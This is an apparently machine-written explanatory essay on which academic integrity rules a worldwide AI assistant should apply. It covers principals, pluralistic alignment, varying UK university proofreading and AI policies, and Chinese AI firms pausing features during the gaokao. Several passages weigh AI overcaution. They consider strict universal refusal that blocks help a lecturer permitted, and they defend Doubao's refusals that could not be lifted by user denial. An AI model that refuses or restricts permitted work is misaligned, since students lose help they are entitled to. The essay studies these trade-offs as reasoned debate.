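# Whose academic integrity rules should a global AI assistant follow?

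## Academic integrity rules and who instructs an AI assistant

Academic integrity is honest conduct in study, assessment and research, as an institution or community defines it in its rules. Universities enforce those rules partly because employers and other universities rely on marks as evidence of what a student can do. How much help a student may take, and from whom, varies by country, university and course.

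AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use the same model to answer students in many countries. Whenever an assistant rewrites a paragraph or declines to, its reply fits some assessors' idea of legitimate help and conflicts with others'. There are four broad answers to whose idea should count. The assistant could apply one standard everywhere. It could apply the rules of the student's country, or of the business that runs the app. It could leave the decision to the student. Or it could follow the rules of whoever marks the work, subject to a minimum standard that applies everywhere. The choice is also a test for pluralistic alignment, a research project that aims to build AI that can serve people with different values, instead of one averaged set of preferences.

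### Five kinds of misconduct

The assessor is the teacher, university or examination board that sets and marks a piece of work. Five terms recur in arguments about integrity, and for each it is easy to find an act that one assessor would allow and another would forbid.

- Plagiarism is presenting another's words or ideas as one's own without the acknowledgement the setting requires. An examiner in a closed-book test may accept a definition that a student memorised from the lecture slides and wrote down without a reference. For coursework, the University of Manchester's *Academic Malpractice Procedure* lists lecture slides among the sources that students must acknowledge.
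- Patchwriting is paraphrase that stays so close to the source that only some words or the sentence order change. A language teacher might set it as an exercise. In an essay at the University of Manchester it is malpractice or, if there is only a little of it, "poor academic practice", which can affect the mark but brings no disciplinary case.
- Collusion is working together on a task that the assessor set as individual work. Suppose a classmate checks an essay's punctuation. Under the University of Leeds' *Assistance with coursework for taught students*, peers may help with proofreading; Manchester Metropolitan University (2021) told its students that nobody within the university can proofread their work.
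- Ghostwriting is writing a text that someone else will present under their own name. Under the policy in the University of Manchester's *AI in Teaching and Learning Policy approved* (2026), one lecturer can let a chatbot draft part of a report while a colleague prohibits AI altogether.
- Contract cheating is having a third party, paid or unpaid, complete assessed work that the student submits as their own. Paid proofreading sits at its edge. The University of Manchester's *University Proofreading Statement* leaves students free to hire an agency, provided that it rewrites nothing. Students at Loughborough risk a contract cheating charge for using a third-party proofreader, according to Loughborough University's *Taught Student Policy Guidance Note for Proofreading Written Work*.

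Students can break academic integrity rules without meaning to. At the University of Manchester, plagiarism can be unwitting, and malpractice includes acts that a student did not intend as cheating. So a student who accepts whatever an assistant offers, believing it to be ordinary help, can still face a disciplinary panel.

Universities also differ on where AI belongs among these terms. The University of Leicester's *Senate regulation 11* treats submitting AI-generated text without acknowledgement as plagiarism. Sheffield Hallam University's *Definitions of Academic Misconduct* lists AI under contract cheating, alongside a person who creates an assignment for someone else. Loughborough University has a separate offence for generative AI, which also covers paraphrasing and translation software. Universities also disagree on whether software should be allowed to do more than a person. The University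 of Leeds lets students pay for an AI tool to proofread their coursework but does not let them pay a person to do it.

Universities also disagree about rewriting and translation. Coventry University lets students ask an AI tool to recommend ways to translate or rephrase parts of their own writing. The University of Birmingham's *Using Grammarly responsibly within your academic work* says an AI tool must not rephrase sentences. Heriot-Watt University's *Student guide to proofreading* (2025) allows students to use a translation tool to understand the instructions, but not to write the content. When the helper is human, the University of Huddersfield's *Human And Computer Proof Reading Policy* prohibits rewriting any section or translating the student's text into English, and King's College London treats third-party editing that changes structure or content as contract cheating. All of these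 universities are British, so the rules differ even within one country.

### Who gives the assistant its instructions

Three parties normally shape what an assistant does with a student's request. The provider is the company that trains the model and sets its outer limits. The operator is the business or institution that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions. The user types the request and usually doesn't see the operator's instructions.

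Anthropic names three "principals" that instruct Claude, its AI model: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for the model, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, under which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also gives each instruction a level of authority, and the model is meant to follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict.

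The assessor, here the lecturer whose rule is at stake, is missing from both lists. The lecturer did not write the operator's instructions, does not see the conversation and cannot correct a wrong guess about what the assignment allows. The lecturer's rule can still affect the model's behaviour. According to Newsroom America, one of the five values in the revised Model Spec is care, which includes attention to the people affected and to relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also discusses the need for good judgment where instructions do not address the situation. But a norm that the model takes into account is weaker than an instruction from someone present, and the model first has to work out what the norm is.

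Researchers on the design of technology call people in the assessor's position indirect stakeholders, because a system affects them although they never use it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the term with a patient whose doctor takes clinical notes with an AI tool. The paper offers no formula for deciding which indirect stakeholders should get priority, but it suggests looking at who has little voice in the design and who is most likely to suffer harm. In the academic case, that could mean the assessor, who may give a mark for work the student did not do, and also the classmates who did their work unaided.

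The assessor's rule can enter the conversation if the student pastes in the assignment brief or if the university supplies the assistant itself. Chambers, in *University of Manchester becomes first in the world to roll out Microsoft*, reported the university's plan to give Microsoft 365 Copilot to all 65,000 students and staff by summer 2026. Supplying the assistant brings the university closer to the operator's role, but it does not by itself bring in the individual lecturer, who at Manchester decides how much AI each assignment allows.

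### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They define three ways a model could be pluralistic instead.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. For a question x, let W(x) be the set of all reasonable answers, where "reasonable" means that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or that large parts of the population would agree. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it presents all the reasonable answers instead of picking one. A steerably pluralistic model also takes an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular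 value, and its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects that attribute. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the distribution of opinions in a population. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model produces that opinion 70% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary alignment training moves models away from this last kind of pluralism. They gave models survey questions about values and a personality inventory before and after the training, then measured how far the distribution of each model's answers was from the distribution of human answers, with zero meaning a perfect match. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and nearly all the other comparisons also showed an increase. The models are now old and the study did not test requests for essays,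 but the results are a reason not to assume that a model's default view of fair help matches the distribution of views among teachers or students.

All three definitions work best when someone asks for an opinion. An Overton-pluralistic answer suits the question "Is it acceptable to have software rewrite my essay?" because the assistant can explain that some universities allow it, some do not, and why. The request "Rewrite my essay" is harder because describing every reasonable view of rewriting doesn't settle whether to do it, and if the assistant does rewrite the essay, the student can submit it whatever caveats come with it. The assistant could do part of the job, such as correcting only the grammar, but that would also follow one rule about proper help and break another.

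A steerable model can write the essay or withhold it, depending on the attribute it receives, but somebody has to choose that attribute. The student, the tutoring company and the lecturer might each choose differently. If the attribute is a nationality, the model may also flatten a varied group into a stereotype, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues raise about broad attributes in general.

Distributional pluralism works worst, at least when applied literally. Suppose 70% of assessors would allow a certain kind of rewriting. A model that matched them would rewrite for seven students in ten and refuse the other three, regardless of what each student's own assessor had decided. Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend it for such uses, and note that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

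A request like this is difficult partly because it contains two questions. The first is whether universities ought to allow rewriting. This is a disagreement about values with several reasonable answers, so the assistant can sensibly show a range of views. The second is whether the brief for one particular essay allows it. That may have a correct answer, in Sorensen and colleagues' sense of one that someone can conclusively verify. Showing a range of views is then a poor substitute for checking the rules, but the assistant often has no source to check.

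In *Position*, Sorensen and colleagues say they do not aim to settle to whom or what a model should be aligned. When discussing a general-purpose system like ChatGPT, they ask, "who is the target distribution?" Ziems and colleagues likewise identify whose values a model should follow as the question that methods for aligning models to human preferences do not address.

### The Manchester case

A student from Chengdu, China, studies at a university in Manchester and uses a tutoring app that a company in Singapore built on another firm's model. The student pastes an essay draft into the app and asks, in Chinese, for a rewrite in polished English. The message includes nothing about the course or the assignment brief.

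The student is invented, but the parties are typical. The provider is the firm that trained the model, the operator is the Singapore company, and the user is the student. The assessor is the lecturer in Manchester who set the essay and the university whose regulations govern how it is marked.

Under a University of Manchester policy that took effect on 1 September 2026, academics must place every summative assessment (one whose mark counts towards the result) in one of four categories: AI Prohibited, AI Minimal, AI Permitted or AI-Integrated. They must state the category in the brief. AI-Integrated, which requires students to use AI, should apply to very few assignments. Carrigan (2026), in *Building a working consensus on AI in teaching and learning*, says most should fall into the middle two categories and expects norms to vary across the university's faculties.

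The boundary between those two categories matters when a student asks an AI assistant to polish a draft. *Preparing for the new AI in Teaching and Learning Policy* (Carrigan, 2026), written for humanities lecturers, suggests asking, as a rule of thumb, whether AI would change what the student is saying or only how they are saying it. Changes only to how they say it, which are roughly what a proofreader might offer, belong in AI Minimal. Any change to the substance belongs in AI Permitted, where the lecturer must specify which uses are acceptable.

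The University of Manchester does not let third-party proofreaders add or rewrite phrases or passages, even though a rewrite may change only the wording. Its *Guidelines* on AI permit a tool to correct grammar and spelling, as long as it doesn't substantively change the content or meaning and the assessment allows it. Students should declare any use of generative AI in assessed work and explain its role, and they must treat its output as they would another person's work. The university's malpractice procedure lists editing by others that the student does not acknowledge as a possible form of contract cheating.

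Manchester Metropolitan University's 2021 guidance, which predates ChatGPT, defined proofreading as checking grammar, spelling, punctuation, formatting and "fluency of writing". It left students to correct errors of content or ideas themselves. The university also gave some students, including first-year undergraduates, access to an outside service that reviews drafts and gives feedback on academic style. The student didn't name either university in the message to the app.

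## One standard for every country

On the universal view, an assistant should apply one integrity rule to everyone, because hiding who did a piece of assessed work is wrong for the same reason in every country. The assistant would therefore not need to know anything about Chengdu, Singapore or Manchester to answer the student from Chengdu. The best argument for this view starts with how people use grades.

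### What grades tell other people

The argument has three steps.

1. A grade tells people outside the classroom what a student can do.
2. If someone else did part of the work and the student hides this, the grade credits the student with ability that the student hasn't shown. What it tells people is then false.
3. This holds wherever people use grades in this way, whatever the local customs about sharing or copying.

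*Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) defends the first two steps. It argues that assessment lets a university certify to society what a student has achieved, and that cheating is a problem because it makes that certification unreliable. In the paper's terms, cheating threatens validity, which is roughly how far a mark supports the conclusions people draw from it. *Passing judgement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses Close's stronger view that informing the wider world is the only legitimate purpose of a grade. The argument holds without that view, because even if a teacher also uses grades to reward effort, hidden help will still mislead employers who read those grades as evidence of ability.

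*From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of engineering students in India, reports that recruiters there screen large groups of graduates using signals such as a grade average above a cut-off, which they assume is harder for weaker candidates to reach. If students can keep up their average with substantial help from AI, a high average becomes easier for everyone to get, and recruiters learn less from it. Employers may then look for other evidence. One participant described job interviews as "a lot harder than what the actual job might be".

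*AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) presents an economic model of a similar process. Workers know their own ability, but employers don't. Early work builds skill, and without AI, employers can also use it to tell more able workers from less able ones. When the model adds an AI industry whose output workers can buy and submit as their own, the ablest workers put in more effort than before. The model is theoretical and the Indian study relies on participants' accounts, but both suggest that hidden help can leave other candidates worse off.

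Howell (2009), in *The Moral and Organizational Implications of Cheating in College*, calls the second step the "deception argument" and applies it to an example. An engineering student who has to memorise formulas for an exam writes them on the brim of her cap, reads them during the exam and passes. According to the deception argument, her grade overstates what she knows, and an employer may hire her because of that grade.

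Howell thinks this argument can fail in two ways. Remembering the formulas may be trivial compared with setting up and solving the problem, in which case her grade is about right. Or her honest classmates may forget the formulas within a week, in which case the cap concealed no real difference in achievement. The deception argument therefore applies only to tasks that matter and measure what they should. Howell thinks the same weakness affects the arguments that cheating betrays trust, deprives the student of learning or exploits the college's reputation. For pointless tasks, he leaves only the objection that a habit of cheating gets in the way of valuable skills.

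A defender of the universal standard can accept all of this and still want the assistant to treat every assignment as a real one. Howell himself thinks an instructor is usually better placed than a student to judge whether a task is worthwhile. An assistant that sees only the student's message is probably worse placed than either.

It is less clear how much AI has distorted grades so far. *AI and the Market for Signals* cites an experiment by Scarfe and colleagues in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written answers, and those answers scored half a grade boundary above real students' work. It also cites a survey estimate that roughly one in ten US undergraduates who use AI have submitted AI-generated content knowing this might not be allowed. Both findings suggest grades should have become noticeably less reliable.

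Yet *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) found only small effects on grades, and these were not robust. For a course fully susceptible to AI substitution, its tests rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a 4-point scale, less than half the step from a B- to a B. Scores on the SAT and ACT, two US admissions tests, also predicted grades about as well after ChatGPT's release as before it. The study covers one university, and an average can hide individual students whose grades are badly wrong. One explanation it offers is that instructors adapted. If so, they kept grades informative, and it isn't obvious how much a stricter assistant would have added.

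### Equal treatment and degrees that cross borders

A single rule gives classmates the same help wherever they seem to come from. If the assistant instead adjusted its rule to each student's apparent country, two students on the same course in Manchester could ask for the same rewrite, one in Chinese and one in English, and get different amounts of help, even though the same lecturer will mark both essays against the same criteria.

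Dawson and colleagues report the philosopher Bouville's objection to this kind of fairness argument, which is that calling cheating an unfair advantage treats education as a race. Where teachers mark against fixed standards, one student's unearned grade shouldn't lower anyone else's. Dawson and colleagues reply that students who graduate without the required abilities devalue their classmates' degrees. Students also compete after graduation if recruiters filter by grade average, as they do in India. But both replies depend on what outsiders infer from grades, so the fairness argument adds less to the argument from function than it first appears to.

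Degrees are also used across borders. An employer in Chengdu who reads a Manchester transcript will not normally know Manchester's rules on proofreading. If honest work meant something different at every university, the employer would have to look up the rules at each applicant's university. The Council of Europe's *Countering education fraud* (2022) lists the mutual recognition of degrees among the things that fraud threatens, along with the international reputation of states and the credibility of regulated professions such as medicine. People who obtain qualifications by fraud can end up working in fields where their lack of skill endangers others.

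The Council of Europe presented *For a quality education free of fraud and corruption*, a recommendation to the governments of all 46 member states, as a response to the need for a common European approach. According to its explanatory memorandum, a common understanding of quality across borders requires broad acceptance of common standards, but policies, regulations and laws need not be identical, and countries may implement the principles in different ways. An employer abroad needs some assurance that a graduate did the work, which is a stronger reason to agree on minimum standards than on every detail of the rules on paraphrasing and proofreading.

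### The standard in writing

Several organisations have tried to write an integrity standard that applies across institutions. The International Center for Academic Integrity's *The Fundamental Values of Academic Integrity* (2021) defines integrity as a commitment to six values: honesty, trust, fairness, respect, responsibility and courage. The center, a US non-profit, published the first five in 1999 and added courage in 2014. It links trust to the value that people outside universities place on degrees, much as the argument from function does.

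The center also gives examples of each value in practice. Some, such as giving credit to the owner of a work, could guide an assistant anywhere. But under responsibility, the center tells people to know and follow their institution's rules, so a student who wants to know whether they may hire a proofreader has to check their university's rules. The center expects the details of integrity programmes to vary between institutions and has no "one-size-fits-all" formula for establishing a climate of integrity.

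The Council of Europe is more specific. It defines education fraud as behaviour "intended to deceive and obtain an unfair advantage", and includes plagiarism, essay mills and doing any part of an enrolled student's required work for them. This definition requires an intention to deceive, but according to the memorandum, a person can plagiarise unintentionally. The Council defines an essay mill as a person or organisation that contracts with students to complete all or part of their assignments for financial gain, and excludes lawful private tutoring. A paid tutoring app that rewrites essays seems to be partly an essay mill and partly a tutor. The Council adopted the text in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and asked for regular review of the definitions as technology changes.

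OpenAI's rule tests the universal view most directly, because it applies to people who use an AI assistant. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit using OpenAI's services for "academic dishonesty". The ban appears under the heading "Empower people", in a passage about deception, exploitation and interference with people's ability to get an education. Since October 2025 OpenAI has had one set of policies for all its products and services, and people who break them may lose access.

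OpenAI does not define academic dishonesty in the policy or specify whose rules determine it. The policy that OpenAI had online in November 2025 already used the phrase, and the changes that OpenAI lists for November 2026 concern other subjects. One could read the ban as a single worldwide standard that OpenAI has yet to spell out, or as a placeholder that each student's university fills in. Howell's account of academic honesty as adherence to the norms of academic institutions supports the second reading, and he adds that those norms vary between institutions, cultures and periods. On that reading, OpenAI applies the same sentence everywhere, but the conduct it forbids differs between courses.

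### Shared values and specific rules

People can agree that students should be honest and still disagree about whether they may use proofreaders, as British universities do. A student may ask a friend to proofread a dissertation at the University of Oxford, but doing so would break the rule in the University of Reading's *Use of editorial and proof-reading services*. The two universities can value honesty equally and still tell students, and anyone who reads their work, to assume different things about it.

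This is a problem for the universal standard because the argument from function depends on the same assumptions. In Howell's example, a second university prints the formulas on the exam paper. A student who reads them there deceives nobody, since her grade isn't meant to show that she memorised them. Similarly, help with English wording may leave a chemistry grade accurate but make a grade in academic writing worthless. Whether a grade is false depends on what it is meant to show, and the assessor largely decides that.

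Official definitions allow for rules to differ. The Council of Europe defines plagiarism as using work without appropriate credit, "especially where originality is expected". Its memorandum uses the UK Quality Assurance Agency's definition of contract cheating, which covers only help that is not authorised or permitted. Dawson and colleagues supply much of the argument from function, but they reject the idea that cheating has "universal rights and wrongs". They point out that some scholars consider it cheating to read a condensed study guide instead of the set text, though most lists of offences don't mention it.

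Defenders of one standard could keep the rule abstract, such as never helping someone misrepresent their work to the person who marks it. This is plausible everywhere, but the assistant can't apply it to a proofreading request until it knows what the marker allows, so the universal standard would still depend mostly on each marker's rules.

Alternatively, the standard could be one concrete, strict rule under which the assistant refuses whatever any serious university forbids. Students would at least know what to expect. But strictness isn't always safe. Carrigan notes that students cannot opt out of AI in Manchester's AI-Integrated assignments, so an assistant that refused to help with those would stop students from doing the work their lecturer had set.

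A third possibility is a universal rule of disclosure, under which the assistant would help with nearly anything and tell the student to declare the help. This fits the argument from function fairly well, because that argument is against hidden help, and a lecturer who knows about the help can mark accordingly. But an employer sees the grade without the declaration, so disclosure helps the employer only if the lecturer adjusts the grade. Disclosure also does not make AI use permissible where the lecturer has banned it.

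The universal standard works best in the clearest cases. If someone else writes a student's whole essay and the student submits it as their own, the grade will be misleading under almost any assignment brief. The standard is much less useful for proofreading and rewriting, where students are more likely to be unsure of the rules.

### Whose idea of an author?

Another objection is to the idea behind the rules, that a piece of writing should have one author who is the source of its words. Writing from Hong Kong, Scollon (1995) argued in *Plagiarism and ideology* that the concept of plagiarism assumes autonomous, rational individuals who originate what they say. He traced this assumption to an ideology dominant in Europe since the Enlightenment, and thought that talking about plagiarism both asserts that ideology and hides it.

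Scollon's case draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who split the idea of a speaker into several roles. One person may voice the words, another may compose them, and a third may be the one whose position they express, as when a press officer reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister. If everyday communication often works like this, an essay whose ideas, words and opinions all come from one person is a special arrangement that some institutions ask for.

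Some history supports Scollon's view. Park (2003) describes how writers struggled to establish that a text was theirs before copyright laws, and notes that Shakespeare both copied and was copied. By the mid-18th century, copyright law had made it clearer what counted as plagiarism, and the public had come to strongly condemn literary theft as immoral. In *Borrowing Others' Words*, Pennycook (1996) argues that plagiarism is not a black-and-white matter that threats and warnings can prevent, and that teachers need to understand how text, memory and learning are connected.

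If Scollon is right, a worldwide assistant with one rule about authorship might spread a Western convention while calling it honesty. One reason to worry is that the four people whom the International Center for Academic Integrity thanks for the third edition of its values all worked at universities in the United States or Canada, although the center wants the text to serve a variety of educational cultures. Shaw (2002) cites a study by Pecorari of the rules at more than fifty universities in Britain, the United States and Australia. All of them defined plagiarism in similar terms and condemned it categorically, but these are three English-speaking countries with closely related academic traditions. Writing researchers have also "fiercely debated" for years whether students' cultures shape how they copy, according to *Plagiarism Across Cultures*.

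One reply is that a rule can begin in one region and still be useful elsewhere. The argument from function does not depend on the idea that writing is the work of a single author. A recruiter in India who filters by grade average needs those grades to reflect the applicants' own abilities, even if the recruiter thinks all writing is collective. Patients likewise need a doctor's exam results to reflect the doctor's own abilities.

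This reply seems right about hidden help that replaces the student's ability, but it is weaker as a defence of rules about phrasing and citation. Suppose a student memorises a well-written paragraph, understands it and reproduces it in an essay without a reference. The grade may still fairly measure what the student knows about the subject. The lecturer may have good reasons to require a reference, such as training students for research, but the argument from function doesn't by itself show that every lecturer should. Scollon and Pennycook therefore do little to weaken the case for banning the submission of someone else's essay, but they make it harder to justify an assistant that treats all close paraphrase as dishonest wherever the student is.

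### One answer for the Manchester student

The student from Chengdu asked the tutoring app to rewrite an essay draft in polished English. Neither OpenAI's two words nor the six values would settle that request. The argument from function gives more guidance. People may read a grade on an English-language essay as evidence that its author can both argue and write in English, and a full rewrite would make the grade unreliable evidence of the author's English. Under a cautious universal rule, the assistant would correct grammar and spelling, explain the corrections and decline to rewrite the rest, whatever country the student was in.

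At Manchester this is a sensible guess. The University of Manchester defines contract cheating as commissioning work from a third party "beyond basic proofreading", so the assistant's help would fall outside that definition. It could still break the lecturer's rule, depending on the assignment's category, which the student didn't mention. If the essay is AI Prohibited, even grammar corrections are not allowed. If it is AI Minimal, they should be acceptable, though the assistant may be stricter than necessary, since that category also allows some polishing. If it is AI Permitted and the brief allows rewriting, the student loses help that the lecturer allowed the whole class to use.

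## The rules of the country or the operator

A worldwide rule about rewriting will be wrong for some students, because assessors set different rules. An assistant could instead follow local rules, in one of two ways. It could follow the rules of the user's country, which may come from its laws, its education ministry or general academic custom, or it could follow the operator's instructions. These can give opposite answers to the same request. Both need a steerable model, whether a country or a company sets the rules it follows.

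### The case for each version

The best argument for following the country's rules is that its government has more right to set them than a foreign company does. Governments run public exams, fund schools and recognise degrees. Citizens who can vote, sue or protest can challenge their government's rules, but they have no comparable way to challenge a company in San Francisco. The argument is weaker where citizens have little say over their government, but even there a ministry has a better claim than a foreign company to set the rules for its own exams.

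A ministry also knows things that a provider may not, such as when an exam takes place and how much depends on it. And if the assistant follows each country's rules, the provider doesn't have to decide whether Scollon was right that the usual idea of plagiarism rests on a European ideology, and can leave that question to the people affected by the answer.

The operator often knows more than the ministry about particular students. A language school knows that today's exercise is to rewrite a paragraph, and a university that supplies its own assistant knows its own regulations. An operator also has customers and contracts, so people have someone to complain to when the assistant gets a rule wrong. The model also receives the operator's instructions directly, whereas it may have to guess the user's country.

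### Can more than one set of rules be right?

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), the philosopher David Wong defends pluralistic relativism, the view that several different moralities can be adequate, although many others are not. His argument gives people who believe in a single correct standard of academic honesty a reason to doubt that following local rules often means following mistaken ones.

1. People developed morality to do certain jobs, mainly to make cooperation possible and to help individuals lead worthwhile lives.
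2. Those jobs, together with human nature, rule out many possible moralities. People are partly selfish, for example, so any adequate morality needs some norm of returning the help one receives.
3. What remains is more than one morality. Two societies can share most of their values, rank them differently (one putting community first, the other individual rights), and both do the jobs well enough.

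Wong's theory is about whole moralities, but the same reasoning can apply to integrity rules, which also serve purposes. Chinese universities mostly select students by a single exam. US applicants also submit years of academic records and personal essays (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*). China therefore most needs to keep the exam secure for a few days in June, while the US needs rules about who may help write application essays. Both systems could select students fairly, but each country's rules would protect the other's system badly.

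The standard objection is that disagreement alone doesn't rule out a single right answer. People once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and one side was wrong. If two countries disagree about ghostwriting, one may be wrong, perhaps because the people who profit from ghostwriting have influence there.

Wong accepts that disagreement alone proves little. He relies instead on an experience he calls moral ambivalence. A person who comes to understand another way of ranking shared values may see why reasonable people would adopt it, and may stop being sure that their own ranking is the only right one. Wong thinks the best explanation is that no ranking is uniquely right. A critic can reply that people would feel the same way about a very hard question that has one right answer. So the objection defeats the quick argument from disagreement, but Wong's own argument depends on which explanation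 of ambivalence is better, which philosophers still dispute.

The assistant may not need to wait for the debate over relativism to be settled. Someone who rejects relativism can still accept that some rules are conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Endangering other drivers is wrong everywhere, but which side is dangerous depends on the country. Many rules about proofreading could also be conventions.

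Even if relativism were true, it wouldn't settle what the assistant should do. If China's rules and Britain's are both adequate, an outsider still needs a reason to defer to one of them in a given case. Wong offers a partial reason in a separate value, accommodation, which means maintaining constructive relations with people whose moral views one does not share. But the assistant can't use accommodation to determine which group a particular student's essay belongs to. Wong's theory also wouldn't support deferring to every local rule, because a code that let students buy their degrees would not serve the purpose of an integrity code, however many people accepted it.

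### China's university entrance exam

The gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, is the clearest real case of AI companies adapting their assistants to one country's exam. About 13.4 million students took it in 2025, according to Ding, and for many it was the only way to impress admissions officials. In 2026, 12.9 million people registered, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

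Concern about photographed exam questions predates chatbots. In June 2021 a student in Hubei province got a phone past an exam's security check. According to 21英语网's *手机进考场?* (2021), which reproduces the education ministry's account, the student photographed questions and sent them out 46 minutes into the exam. They went to Xiaoyuan Souti, an app that let users search for answers by photographing a question. According to Lee (2021), the app's maker said it had given no answer and had reported the case to the authorities. That December the education ministry blocked such apps until they obtained approval to help primary and middle school students, according to Sixth Tone's *China Blocks Apps Helping Students With Their Homework*.

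AI companies first restricted their chatbots widely for the gaokao during exam hours from 7 to 10 June 2025, and they did so again in June 2026. The table's 2025 details come mainly from City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Its 2026 details come from *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, for which two Southern Metropolis Daily journalists, 伍 and 霍 (2026), ran a test on 7 June using a screenshot of a mock exam paper.

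| Assistant | June 2025 | 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Rejected photos of exam questions but identified landscapes | Refused the mock paper before the exam began |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Refused to analyse or summarise images | Refused the mock paper during the exam |
| Qwen, also called Tongyi (Alibaba) | Refused to answer photographed questions but recognised other images | Refused the mock paper during the exam |
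| Quark (Alibaba) | Closed its question-answering service but still recognised ordinary images | Not in the test |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused every image | Not in the test |
| DeepSeek | Had similar restrictions | Refused the mock paper during the exam |

The 2026 restrictions applied session by session. One of the journalists received a message from Doubao that the function was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. The other, using a different phone, saw only a notice that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. A user who gets the second message can't tell that the upload failed because of an exam rule.

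Accounts differ on how far the restrictions went. *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (申, 2026), a commentary published on a state news site the day before the exam, included essay generation among the functions that companies had switched off. Once the exam was under way, *大厂AI，激战高考* (王, 2026) reported that text conversations were working as usual and that the assistants could still identify scenery and food. If so, a candidate with a hidden phone could have typed in a question, though that takes longer than photographing it. Lee explains that photo search became popular partly because it spares users from typing difficult characters, mathematical symbols and equations.

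#### The government's part

It is unclear whether the government ordered any of this. In its admissions notice of January 2026, the education ministry told provinces to keep high-tech cheating tools out of exam rooms and to clean up exam-related content online, but it gave no instruction about AI assistants (教育部, 2026). Zou (2026), in *Education ministry calls for safe, fair college entrance examination*, reported that government agencies held a conference on exam security in April, where preventing high-tech cheating was again one of the tasks.

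The companies seemed to expect restrictions before they received any order. According to City News Service, when a Chinese news outlet contacted them on 26 May, a Doubao representative confirmed that photo-based problem-solving would stop but said official notices had not yet arrived. Baidu had received no directive. A representative of iFlytek, another AI company, had no concrete instructions either but thought all the major models would probably have some limits. Three days later, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that all the main platforms it had contacted would apply special controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026).

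Commentators in China presented the pause as the companies' own decision. 申 called it technical self-discipline, and *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026) described an industry consensus. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from NTU, a university in Singapore, also called the 2025 restrictions voluntary but added that many people saw them as coordinated. Most plausibly, the companies knew what officials wanted and acted together, whether or not they also received private instructions.

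They had other reasons to cooperate. Organising cheating in the gaokao carries up to seven years in prison in serious cases, according to 新华网's *公安机关、教育部门提醒2026年高考考生诚信赴考* (2026). The companies also compete to advise families on university applications after the results come out, and a cheating scandal would hurt that business. Xinhua reported that more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on a single day in June 2025.

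Following a country's rules is appealing partly because it offers accountability. Citizens can read a published order and argue with it. If companies act on an unwritten custom instead, it is harder to know whom to hold responsible when the restriction is too broad.

#### The public debate

Asia Business Daily reported that some Chinese internet users asked why the restrictions were necessary when exam security was already so strict. Exam centres ban phones and use signal jammers. Others replied that people can hide smart devices and that AI answers too quickly for traditional surveillance to keep up. Xie Yongjiang, who directs an institute of internet governance and law in Beijing, defended the restrictions on similar grounds, arguing that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in an exam's organisation (quoted in Shan, 2026, *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*).

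The Hubei case partly supports Xie, since a phone got into an exam room and the student sent out questions. But the app gave no answer, even though there was no industry-wide pause. Nobody appears to have measured how much cheating the restrictions prevented in 2025 or 2026.

The restrictions also affected people who were not taking the exam. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that some university students lost access to AI tools. Asia Business Daily reported that online homework services for younger pupils were also due to restrict their question-answering functions in 2026. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Doubao refused to answer an uploaded question, then gave the same refusal after the user said it was not from the gaokao.

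That refusal is frustrating but hard to avoid. Doubao can't verify where a question comes from, and a candidate who has smuggled in a phone will also be willing to lie about being in an exam. If users could lift the restriction by denying it, the restriction would stop almost nobody. The inconvenience to everyone else is reasonable for a few hours on a few days. It would be much harder to defend if companies blocked photographed homework all year because some of it might be an exam.

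There doesn't appear to be a documented case of AI companies outside China pausing functions for a national exam. The gaokao is unusually well suited to such a pause, because millions of candidates sit it on the same dates and the most popular assistants belong to Chinese companies. It is also an easy case for the view that an assistant should follow the country's rules, because the state runs the exam, so following the country and following the assessor lead to the same result. The view has difficulties when the two lead to different results.

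### A student with two countries

If the student from Chengdu is at home in June and sends a Chinese assistant a photo of a problem sheet for the Manchester course during gaokao hours, the assistant refuses. The restriction, which exists to protect the exam, applies because of where the student is. The problem sheet has nothing to do with the gaokao, and the lecturer in Manchester may have allowed AI for it.

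"The user's country" could mean the country that issued the student's passport, the country where the student is now, or the country where the university is. These often differ for students abroad, so anyone who argues that the assistant should follow the rules of the user's country needs a way to choose among them.

When a dispute involves several countries, courts often ask which country has the closest connection to the matter. An assistant could use the same test to choose between two countries' rules. For an essay or a problem sheet, the closest connection would normally be to the country where the university marks it and awards the degree. This is better than applying the stricter country's rules, which looks cautious but, in the problem-sheet example, protects nobody and takes away help that the lecturer may have allowed.

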